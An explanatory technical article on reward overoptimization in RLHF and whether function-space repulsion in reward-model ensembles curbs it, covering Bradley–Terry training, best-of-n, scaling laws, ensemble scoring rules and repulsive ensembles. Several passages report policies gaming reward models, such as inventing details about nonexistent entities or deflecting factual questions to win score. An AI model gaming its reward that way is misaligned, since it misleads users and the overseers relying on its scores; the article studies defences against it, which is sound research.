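# Whether function-space repulsion in reward model ensembles curbs reward overoptimization

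## Reward models, overoptimization and ensembles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of quality. People compare pairs of responses, a separate network called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and developers then adjust the language model, called the policy, until its responses score well. Because the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, some of its scores are wrong, and strong optimization tends to lead the policy to the responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward overoptimization. One family of defences trains several reward models (an ensemble) and discounts a high score when they disagree on it. Function-space repulsion is a proposed addition to that defence. It adds a training term that pushes the members' scores apart on chosen inputs, so that they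 disagree where the comparisons don't determine the right score.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x becomes

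P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison, with y_c the response the person chose and y_r the one they rejected, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

When the two responses score equally, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the reward model assigns the person's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

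The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both scores doesn't change it, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. This doesn't matter for a single reward model that ranks responses. In an ensemble, however, two members with identical preferences can score the same response three points apart and appear to disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that come with uncertainty estimates, addresses this by penalizing the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which draws all members toward a common zero.

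### Optimizing a policy against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters stay as they were, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, and researchers measure how far it has moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. For best-of-n the usual formula is

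KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from an argument about ranks. Let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that a given response outscores. For an ordinary draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density over these winners gives the formula. The KL divergence is about 1.8 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) for 16 draws, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

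The argument assumes that no two draws tie, but sometimes they do. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound rather than the exact value. In its counterexample, a policy has two equally likely responses, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, which is a fair assumption for long free-form answers but not for one-word answers.

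Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy's parameters instead. It samples responses, scores them, and makes many small updates that raise the probability of the high scorers. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ the policy before optimization, and β a weight the developer sets. Averaged over sampled responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this penalty. It has rivals: *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a penalty on the training gradients in its place and found that it did better in most settings, with the clearest advantage when the reward model was weak.

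### Overoptimization

Checking whether a policy is really improving requires a measure of quality that the policy was not optimizing, and collecting enough human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true preference. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized policies against these smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

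The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with α and β constants fitted to each reward model (this β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, so that all the optimization has bought nothing. They settled on this form from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment with n up to 60,000. As reward models grew, β shrank smoothly. More training comparisons helped too, though below about 2,000 of them the reward models barely beat chance.

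Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to optimization moving the policy away from the kind of response the comparisons covered, into a region where patterns in the training data no longer hold. For example, a reward model may have learned, correctly for its data, that longer answers are better, and then keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Independent, well-behaved noise in the learned score would not explain the fall, because selecting partly for noise would make the true value rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. This explanation is an interpretation of the curves, and they did not measure it separately. It matters here because function-space repulsion is supposed to work in the region outside the data.

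Their finding about the KL penalty also explains some of the interest in ensembles. In their reinforcement learning runs, the penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, much as ending training sooner would, and didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. They warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings. If it holds, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The whole setup may also be too easy a test, because reward models, including the gold network that stands in for human judgment, may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a person.

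Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) refined earlier results with larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Once K passes about log M, the comparisons hold no more information for the optimization to use. In their best-of-n tests, the peak gain closely followed the predicted √log M, which rises by only about 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

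Their upper bound applies to any method that uses the comparisons, including an ensemble trained on them. Their model is idealized, since it assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent and that nothing carries over from pretraining. Under those assumptions, an ensemble could keep a policy near its peak but could not raise the bound.

Reward models differ in which responses they overrate. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared two reward models of matched accuracy. One overrated confident specifics, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent entities in 97 to 100 percent of test questions. The other overrated displays of diligence, and its policies deflected 67 to 98 percent of factual questions. Between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in learned reward did not reflect better quality. Gold reward levelled off rather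 than falling, so these experiments are a milder case than the curves of Gao and colleagues. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for a measurable decline under a stronger evaluation signal.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, draw the standard distinction between two reasons a reward model can be unsure of a comparison. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from irreducible randomness in the data. For example, if half of all readers prefer a terse summary and half prefer a fuller one, more labels won't change the split. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data could reduce it. An ensemble is meant to detect only epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving estimate it from disagreement among the ensemble's members, and estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the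 members' combined prediction.

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires several models. Suppose an ensemble of two predicts the probability that readers prefer the first of two summaries. The average prediction is 0.5 if both members predict 0.5, and also if one predicts 0.05 and the other 0.95. In both cases the variance of the predicted label is 0.25, which is the sum of the variance between the members' predictions (epistemic) and the average variance within each prediction (aleatoric). These are 0 and 0.25 in the first case, and about 0.20 and 0.05 in the second. A single model's prediction of 0.5 would not distinguish the two cases.

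*RewardUQ* points out that the usual Bradley–Terry setup treats the underlying reward as a fixed number and puts all the randomness in the person's choice, so any spread in the ensemble members' scores counts as epistemic uncertainty.

That is a modelling assumption, and so is treating disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply these concepts to language-model agents, describes a case in which learning has left only two possible models, which make contradictory predictions with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest under one definition, because the models disagree completely, but close to zero under another, because so few models remain. A third definition is based on how well the training data support a prediction, which is closest to what one wants to know about a response far from any training comparison. Ensemble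 disagreement measures this support at best indirectly.

### Three ways to combine the members

The k members of an ensemble each score the same response, and their scores must be combined into the single number the policy is optimized against. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) defined the rules below for combining them and found that the second and third reduced overoptimization in their experiments.

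- The mean: (1/k) Σ rᵢ.
- The minimum: the lowest rᵢ.
- The mean minus λ times the variance: r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)², where r̄ is the mean and λ sets the price of disagreement.

The minimum and the variance rule are conservative scoring rules because disagreement between members lowers the score. The mean is not conservative, since one member's gross overestimate still raises it. In a hypothetical example, five members score three responses to one prompt, with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues. Response A is decent. Response B is worse, but a single member badly overrates it. Response C is bad, but every member overrates it, perhaps because it sounds confident while relying on made-up details.

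| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 6.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because one ensemble member gives B a score of 6.0. The minimum ignores that score. The variance rule includes it in the average but penalizes the spread by subtracting half of B's variance (3.83) from its mean (2.1). Both conservative rules rank A above B.

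The variance rule penalizes outliers in either direction, so a response that one member wrongly scores low loses twice, through the mean and through the penalty. Its λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a value tuned for one set of reward models may not suit another. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the rules as limits or truncations of a single pessimistic expression. One expression with this property is −(1/η) log of the average of e^(−η rᵢ). It approaches the mean as η goes to zero and the minimum as η grows, and cutting off its series expansion after two terms gives the variance rule with λ = η/2. For B at η = 1, the full expression gives 1.33 and the truncated version gives 0.18, so the variance rule can be much harsher than the expression it approximates. A still ranks first under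 both.

Response C beats A and B under every rule. Coste and colleagues argue for taking the minimum because a single member that does not overestimate the reward is enough to protect the policy, but every member overestimates C. The members' scores for C also agree almost perfectly, and their variance is the same as for A, so penalizing variance does not help at any value of λ.

### The three links

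Function-space repulsion is an attempt to make C look more like B. Suppose it lowered two of the five scores for C from 4.0 to 1.0. The mean would drop to 2.8, the minimum to 1.0 and the variance rule to 1.72, and both conservative rules would now choose A. For this to happen in practice, and to be of any use, three links have to hold:

1. Repulsion creates disagreement where the policy goes. Pushing members apart on some set of training inputs is no help if they still agree on the responses that optimization later produces.
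2. That disagreement tracks error. If repulsion also took three points off the same two members' scores for A, the variance rule would give A −0.28 and the minimum would give it −1.0, and C would win again.
3. Penalizing the disagreement keeps the policy from exploiting the errors. Even a good warning signal has gaps, and optimization is a search for them: a best-of-n search over 60,000 responses needs only one bad response that all the members still rate highly.

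## How function-space repulsion works

Whether those links hold depends on how the repulsion term affects the ensemble members during training. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, and its inventors tested it on small regression and image networks. Mathematically, it requires only a network that maps inputs to outputs and a loss derived from a probability. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss meets both requirements.

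### Independent training

Let θ stand for all the parameters of one reward model and D for the comparisons. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the probability of each setting of the parameters in the light of the data:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ).

The first factor is the probability that a reward model with parameters θ assigns to the recorded choices. Its logarithm is the negative of the Bradley–Terry loss summed over all comparisons. The second factor is the prior, which is how plausible θ is before any comparisons are seen. A normal prior centred on zero has the same effect as weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters.

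Ordinary training is gradient ascent on the logarithm of this posterior. With step size ε, member i moves by

θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε ∇ log p(θᵢ | D)

until it reaches a local peak, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A naive ensemble runs the same procedure n times. The update for member i contains no reference to any other member, so nothing prevents two of them from ending up as the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, list what is left to keep them apart: random initialization, the noise from training on small batches, and the number of local peaks. None of these has any necessary connection with how much the data leave open. D'Angelo and Fortuin also cite an earlier finding that, as the number of parameters goes to infinity, an ensemble's test error converges to that of a single network.

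From a Bayesian perspective, the ensemble members should be a sample from the posterior. Their scores would then nearly agree where the comparisons determine the score and differ where many scores fit the comparisons equally well. Gradient ascent doesn't produce such a sample, because it moves every member to a peak of the posterior.

### Stein variational gradient descent

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, proposed a way to get the spread while keeping the simplicity of gradient ascent. Their method, SVGD for short, moves n models (they call them particles) at the same time:

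θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε · (1/n) Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇ log p(θⱼ | D) + ∇ⱼ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ],

where ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to θⱼ. The kernel k measures similarity. The usual choice is k(θ, θ′) = exp(−‖θ − θ′‖²/h), which equals 1 for identical parameters and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how far apart counts as far.

The first term in the brackets pulls members uphill. Each member follows an average of everyone's gradients, in which similar members have the most weight. The second term is the repulsion. For this kernel it works out as (2/h)(θᵢ − θⱼ) k(θⱼ, θᵢ), which points from member j toward member i and so drives i away from j. Liu and Wang didn't simply add a repulsive force because it seemed useful. They asked which smooth movement of the whole set reduces the KL divergence between the members' distribution and the posterior fastest, and both terms came out of the answer. (This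 is the same KL divergence that measures how far a policy has moved, here applied to distributions over models.)

SVGD reduces to plain gradient ascent in two cases. With one particle, the repulsion is zero. With many particles and a bandwidth that shrinks to zero, the particles stop influencing one another and climb independently to their local peaks. Liu and Wang recompute the bandwidth at every step as h = m²/log n, where m is the median distance between the n particles. This "median heuristic" roughly balances a particle's own gradient against the influence of all the others. Most later work on repulsion uses it.

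The simplest demonstration in the original paper on Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) uses a target distribution with two peaks, at −2 and 2, and 100 particles that start around −10, where the target has almost no probability. The particles reached both peaks. On nine of ten standard regression datasets, 20 small neural networks trained with SVGD had lower average test error than a specialized Bayesian method, though some margins were slight. *Stein Variational Policy Gradient* (2017) applied the same update to a set of reinforcement-learning policies.

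### Why distance between weights misleads

Liu and Wang's original SVGD keeps the ensemble members' parameters apart. With neural networks, this can fail to make the members' predictions differ, because very different parameters can encode the same function.

In a network with one input and two hidden units, the first unit might have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second might have 3 and −1. Swapping the two units changes the list of weights from (1, 3, 2, −1) to (3, 1, −1, 2), but the output stays the same for every input because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The two lists are about 5.1 apart, and a kernel with h = 1 gives them a similarity of about 5 × 10⁻¹², so two copies of one function count as almost perfectly diverse. A layer of 50 hidden units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ such orderings, and other symmetries, such as flipping signs, add more.

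Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019) point out in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* that the posterior over weights has a huge number of peaks that lie far apart but represent the same function. A set of particles that occupies many of these peaks may approximate the posterior over weights reasonably well, but its members never disagree, so it predicts no better than a single network. They tested this on 20 noisy observations of a curve, using 50 particles and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They compared the results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the true posterior for networks this small. Weight-space methods severely underestimated the uncertainty, and the problem grew with network size until all of these methods had collapsed onto a single function.

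*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports results for ensembles of image classifiers that share one network and differ only in their final layer. In its experiments, a penalty on similar weights raised an index of weight diversity from 0.04 to 0.98 without a matching gain in output diversity. A penalty on the outputs was significantly better at flagging images far from the training data and did not reduce accuracy.

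### Moving the method to function space

The remedy of Wang and colleagues was to treat each member's outputs, instead of its weights, as the thing to be moved. For a reward model the outputs on a batch of responses x are simply a list of scores, f(x). One computes the SVGD direction for that list, which says how each score should change, and then finds a change in the weights that produces roughly this change in the scores:

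θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε (∂fᵢ(x)/∂θᵢ)ᵀ v(fᵢ(x)),

where v is the SVGD direction and the matrix in front of it is the transposed Jacobian. The Jacobian has a row for each response and a column for each parameter, and its entries tell how much each score moves when each parameter does.

Backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network, starts from a desired change in the output and passes it back to the weights through the Jacobian. Function-space repulsion replaces only that desired change, so an existing training program needs few changes. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary weight-space update and computing only the kernel from outputs, but this did not work in their experiments.

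The functions can't be evaluated on every possible input because there are infinitely many, so the method evaluates them on a fresh batch at each step, made up of training examples and draws from some other distribution. Which distribution to use for reward models is a large, separate question. The posterior over functions also involves a prior over functions, which has no usable formula for a neural network. The method approximates this prior by drawing random networks from the weight prior and fitting a normal distribution to their outputs on the batch.

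In the curve-fitting test, the function-space version gave roughly the same uncertainty as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Its error rate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was 1.21 percent, compared with 1.29 percent for the best competing Bayesian method. On a harder image dataset, the function-space version with eight members resisted adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) better than an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

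The test most similar to reward optimization used two contextual bandits, problems in which a program chooses actions repeatedly and learns only the payoffs of the actions it chose. Bad uncertainty estimates cause lasting harm in these problems because they determine which data the program sees next. On one problem, function-space SVGD had a cumulative loss of 7.5, compared with 42.2 for an ensemble trained on resampled data. On the other, the resampled ensemble did better, with a loss of 2.7 against 4.4. These results may not carry over to reward models, because a bandit program uses uncertainty to decide what to explore and so collects the missing data, while conservative scoring uses it to avoid uncertain responses and gets no new comparisons.

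### D'Angelo and Fortuin's update

D'Angelo and Fortuin kept the step through the Jacobian and changed what goes into it. Their update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε (∂fᵢ/∂θᵢ)ᵀ [ ∇ log p(fᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(fᵢ, fⱼ) / Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ) ],

where fᵢ is member i's list of outputs on the current batch and the gradients inside the brackets are with respect to fᵢ.

The fraction is the gradient of the logarithm of a kernel density estimate, a smooth approximation of the distribution the members come from. The estimate is the average of small bumps, each shaped like the kernel and centered on one member. Each member therefore moves toward higher posterior probability and away from places where the ensemble is already crowded. If the members' density matched the posterior exactly, the two gradients would cancel everywhere and movement would stop. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the continuous version of this process is a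 gradient flow that steadily lowers the KL divergence from the ensemble to the posterior.

The new update drops SVGD's averaging of gradients across members for several reasons. Kernels measure similarity poorly in high dimensions, so the averaging weights are unreliable. When the posterior has several peaks, a gradient from a member near one peak can be wrong for a member near another. In function space, SVGD also averages the members' gradients with respect to their outputs but sends the result back through only one member's Jacobian, and it measures similarity on a handful of inputs, where two functions may look closer than they are. In the new update, each member follows its own gradient, as in independent training, and repulsion is the only link between members.

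### How strong the push is

The size of the repulsion depends on the distance between the reward models' scores. When two models' scores for one response differ by d and h = 1, the kernel is k = exp(−d²) and the repulsion on each model is 2dk/(1 + k). The 1 in the denominator is the model's similarity to itself.

| Difference in scores | Kernel | Push on each member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.961 | 0.196 |
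| 0.5 | 0.779 | 0.438 |
| 0.86 | 0.477 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |

The repulsion between two members is strongest when they differ by about 0.86. It weakens at larger differences, so it doesn't drive members apart without limit. It also weakens as the members become more alike, and it is zero when they are identical. Repulsion of this kind can therefore only enlarge a difference that initialization or training noise has already created.

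The median heuristic strengthens repulsion at short range. For two members whose outputs differ by d, it sets the bandwidth h to d²/log 2, so the kernel is always one half and the push is about 0.46/d. At a difference of 0.2, the push is 2.3, compared with 0.196 when h is fixed at 1, so near-copies separate quickly. D'Angelo and Fortuin found that an adaptive bandwidth worked better than any single fixed value they tried.

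The distance between the members depends on the data. Suppose the posterior for this one score is normal with standard deviation s. A member at distance a from the centre is then pulled back toward it with strength a/s². Under the median heuristic, this pull balances the repulsion when each member is about 0.48s from the centre. If the comparisons give no information about the response and s is 1, the two scores settle about 0.96 apart. If the comparisons pin the score down to within 0.1, they settle about 0.1 apart. This scaling is desirable, and a fixed bandwidth of 1 would have lost it by making the two members merge in the second case.

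When a batch contains several responses, the kernel depends on the total distance over the batch, and the push on each score is proportional to the members' existing difference on that response. If two members differ by 1.0 on one response and by 0.1 on another, the first gets ten times the push. A response like C in the earlier example, which every member overrated by nearly the same amount, would therefore get one of the weakest direct pushes in the batch. Its scores could still separate indirectly, because all the scores depend on the same parameters and a push on one response also moves others, but the formula isn't designed to cause this.

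### What "converges to the posterior" assumes

D'Angelo and Fortuin's proof that repulsive ensembles are Bayesian holds in the limit where the number of members goes to infinity and the bandwidth shrinks, so that the kernel density estimate becomes exact. A small ensemble can be far from that limit. In the two-member example, the members would have to sit a distance s from the centre to match the posterior's standard deviation, about twice as far out as they do.

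D'Angelo and Fortuin acknowledge the weakness of the density estimate and tried two more elaborate estimators of the same gradient. They left explicit convergence bounds to future work, along with the question of how the Jacobian step affects the argument. Some exact results exist for finite sets of particles. *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Moment Matching* (Liu and Wang, 2018) proves that once SVGD reaches a fixed point, any number of particles gives exactly the right average for a family of functions determined by the kernel. With a linear kernel and a normal posterior, that family covers the mean and the variance. But the theorem is about SVGD with its gradient averaging in place, and the posterior of a large reward model is nothing like a normal distribution.

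For an ensemble of four or five reward models, the Bayesian argument is a reason to expect repulsion to push the models in a sensible direction, but it doesn't guarantee that they will disagree by the right amount.

### The loss in practice

Nobody has to code the Jacobian by hand. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, a particle-physics paper, turn the update into a loss that standard software can minimize. In the notation used here,

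L = Σᵢ [ −(1/B) Σ_b log p(y_b | x_b, θᵢ) + (β/N) · Σⱼ k(fᵢ, f̂ⱼ) / Σⱼ k(f̂ᵢ, f̂ⱼ) ].

B is the batch size, N the number of training examples and β the strength of the repulsion. For reward models, the first part would be the Bradley–Terry loss. The hats mark a stop-gradient, which means the software uses a quantity's current value but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. Only the fᵢ in the numerator is differentiated, so each member moves away from the others' current outputs, and the derivative of the fraction is exactly D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsion term. Backpropagation then handles the Jacobian. This version also avoids the awkward prior over functions, because it leaves the rest of the posterior gradient in weight space.

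The fraction in this loss always equals 1 because the hatted and unhatted outputs have the same values and differ only in how the software differentiates them. The repulsion therefore adds a constant to the reported loss, so the loss curve doesn't show whether the members are separating. To find out, a developer has to measure the members' disagreement directly.

Because of the factor 1/N, multiplying the whole loss by N gives a sum over N training examples plus one repulsion term per member. Bahl and colleagues note that β should strictly be 1, which makes sense for a posterior because more data should leave less room for disagreement. With Gao and colleagues' 100,000 comparisons, however, each member would have one repulsion term beside 100,000 data terms. A developer can raise β to get more disagreement, but the members then no longer approximate the posterior, even in the limit.

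### D'Angelo and Fortuin's experiments

The experiments below give evidence on whether repulsion creates disagreement away from the training data and whether that disagreement is informative. None of them involves a language model or a policy being optimized, so they apply to reward models only by analogy.

The first task is curve fitting, like that of Wang and colleagues. D'Angelo and Fortuin drew 45 points with inputs between 1.5 and 2.5 and another 45 between 4.5 and 6, leaving a gap. They trained 50 small networks by each method and compared the spread of their predictions with the spread from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference. The plain ensemble and both methods with repulsion in weight space were overconfident in the gap, where many curves fit the data. Both function-space methods followed the reference closely.

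The two function-space methods differed on a second task, which had 200 points in five clusters on a ring. SVGD in function space was overconfident far from the clusters, while D'Angelo and Fortuin's update was confident only near them. This is their best direct evidence for dropping the gradient averaging. The results for each of these two tasks come from a single random seed and a visual comparison of plots.

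Two image experiments, each run with five seeds, tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty could tell foreign images from ordinary test images. In one, 50 small networks learned to classify FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and were then also given handwritten digits. In the other, 20 larger ResNet32 networks learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and were then also given pictures of house numbers. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random foreign image gets a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was computed both for the entropy of the averaged prediction, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and for the members' disagreement, which is meant to isolate the epistemic part.

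| Training images and method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FashionMNIST** | | | |
| Plain ensemble | 91.12 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| Ensemble with varied hyperparameters | 91.16 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| SVGD in function space | 89.88 | 0.956 | 0.975 |
| Repulsion in weight space | 91.24 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Repulsion in function space | 91.26 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
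| Plain ensemble | 85.55 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Ensemble with varied hyperparameters | 84.74 | 0.789 | 0.743 |
| SVGD in function space | 84.51 | 0.783 | 0.712 |
| Repulsion in weight space | 85.90 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Repulsion in function space | 84.89 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

(The two repulsion rows are for the version with the kernel density estimate.)

On FashionMNIST, function-space repulsion slightly beat the plain ensemble on all three measures. But an ensemble whose members had different strengths of weight decay, and did not interact, detected the digits about as well.

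CIFAR-10 is the more realistic test, and the results there are mixed. Function-space repulsion made the members' disagreement a better sign of a foreign image, as intended, raising AUROC from 0.736 to 0.758. But accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and the AUROC for detection by entropy fell from 0.843, the best of any detector, to 0.791. D'Angelo and Fortuin state in their table's caption that all their methods improve on plain ensembles in accuracy and diversity, but function-space repulsion was less accurate than the plain ensemble on CIFAR-10.

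It is not clear how much this should worry people who build reward models. Conservative scoring penalizes disagreement between members, so the last column is the relevant one, and function-space repulsion beat the plain ensemble there on both datasets. However, the gain on CIFAR-10 is only 0.02, and a less accurate reward model gives the policy more errors to exploit. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the general trade-off. An ensemble's loss can be written as the average loss of its members minus a term for their diversity, so more diversity lowers the ensemble's loss if the average stays the same. In practice, methods that increase diversity tend to change the members' own errors too, so the ensemble's loss can rise or fall.

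### Repulsive ensembles since 2024

Physicists have adopted repulsive ensembles more readily than other researchers. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, lists applications to analyzing particle collisions, calibrating detector energies and estimating cosmological parameters. It also says that ensembles without repulsion are among the most widely used methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, and attributes their popularity to their simplicity and strong results.

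Bahl and colleagues report the least encouraging result. They trained networks to predict how likely a certain collision between gluons is, using about 770,000 training examples and β = 1, and the repulsive kernel had "hardly any impact" in their set-up. Members with different initializations were already reaching different solutions. The factor 1/N, which makes the repulsion very weak in a dataset that large, may also have contributed. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was well calibrated on both the full dataset and a tenth of it, whereas a competing Bayesian network became overconfident by a factor of about two on the full dataset. But if the kernel made so little difference, the good calibration came mostly from using an ensemble. The members' separate estimate of noise and model limitations (the physicists' "systematic" uncertainty) was too large for the averaged prediction,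 and Bahl and colleagues had to shrink it to about a quarter of its size.

*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) compares repulsive and plain ensembles of classifiers that separate real events, such as supernovae, from artefacts in telescope images. The test set had 4,820 detections that people had inspected and labelled. The repulsive ensemble's probabilities were very slightly better, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.308 against 0.314 and a calibration error of 0.051 against 0.054. A third measure of probability quality was equal for both.

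The repulsive ensemble did slightly worse than the plain one at showing higher uncertainty on detections that ought to be hard to classify. The correlation between uncertainty and signal clarity was −0.271 for the repulsive ensemble and −0.290 for the plain one, where more negative is better. For supernovae, the correlation between uncertainty and time from peak brightness was 0.198 for the repulsive ensemble and 0.221 for the plain one, where higher is better. A method that needed less compute beat both ensembles on all three measures of probability quality. It used only two networks, trained together, and took repeated predictions from each while randomly switching off some of its units.

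## The view that reward ensembles fail because their members are too alike

Bahl and colleagues found that repulsion added little to their networks, which started from different random weights. Reward models rarely do. Developers usually copy one pretrained language model several times and give each copy a new final layer with random weights, so the members differ in only a tiny fraction of their weights when training begins. Some researchers suspect that this similarity is why reward ensembles give poor warning of their mistakes, and conclude that developers must deliberately make the members diverse.

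### What the members inherit

The extreme case is an ensemble whose members share the whole pretrained network and differ only in their final layers. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding, and each member computes its score from that list. If an accurate biography and one with an invented award produce the same embedding, every member gives the two biographies equal scores. Adding members or pushing their outputs apart doesn't help. The score that both biographies receive may vary from member to member, but no member can score the accurate one higher.

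Reward training often updates the whole network, so members can move away from the shared embedding. Fine-tuning needs relatively few comparisons because it keeps most of what the model learned in pretraining, and Gleave and Irving conjecture that members can't move far from the pretrained model without losing this benefit. Members that stay close to it keep the benefit but resemble each other. Developers can't easily make up for the loss by collecting more comparisons, since 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work.

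Experiments on image classifiers partly support the conjecture. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five networks from one pretrained network and blended the weights of pairs in varying proportions. Accuracy did not drop much at any proportion, which suggests the networks lay in one connected region of good solutions, or basin. When the researchers used higher learning rates and longer training to drive members out of the basin, both the individual members and the ensemble got worse.

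But the basin still contained useful diversity. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned one network normally, then started the others from it with settings chosen to make them explore more of the basin. For networks pretrained with labels, this raised ensemble accuracy on SUN-397, a dataset of scene photographs, from 62.2 to 64.2 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for members pretrained separately. It slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 97.5 to 97.4 percent. So the trade-off exists, at least for images, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always strike the best balance. These results are about accuracy, and an ensemble can become more accurate without getting better at flagging its errors.

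### Bootstrapped ensembles on summaries

Gleave and Irving tested reward ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Their main model had 417 million parameters. They gave each member a new random final layer. To make members differ, they also varied each one's training data through a form of bootstrapping, in which every comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all. They then fine-tuned every layer of every member.

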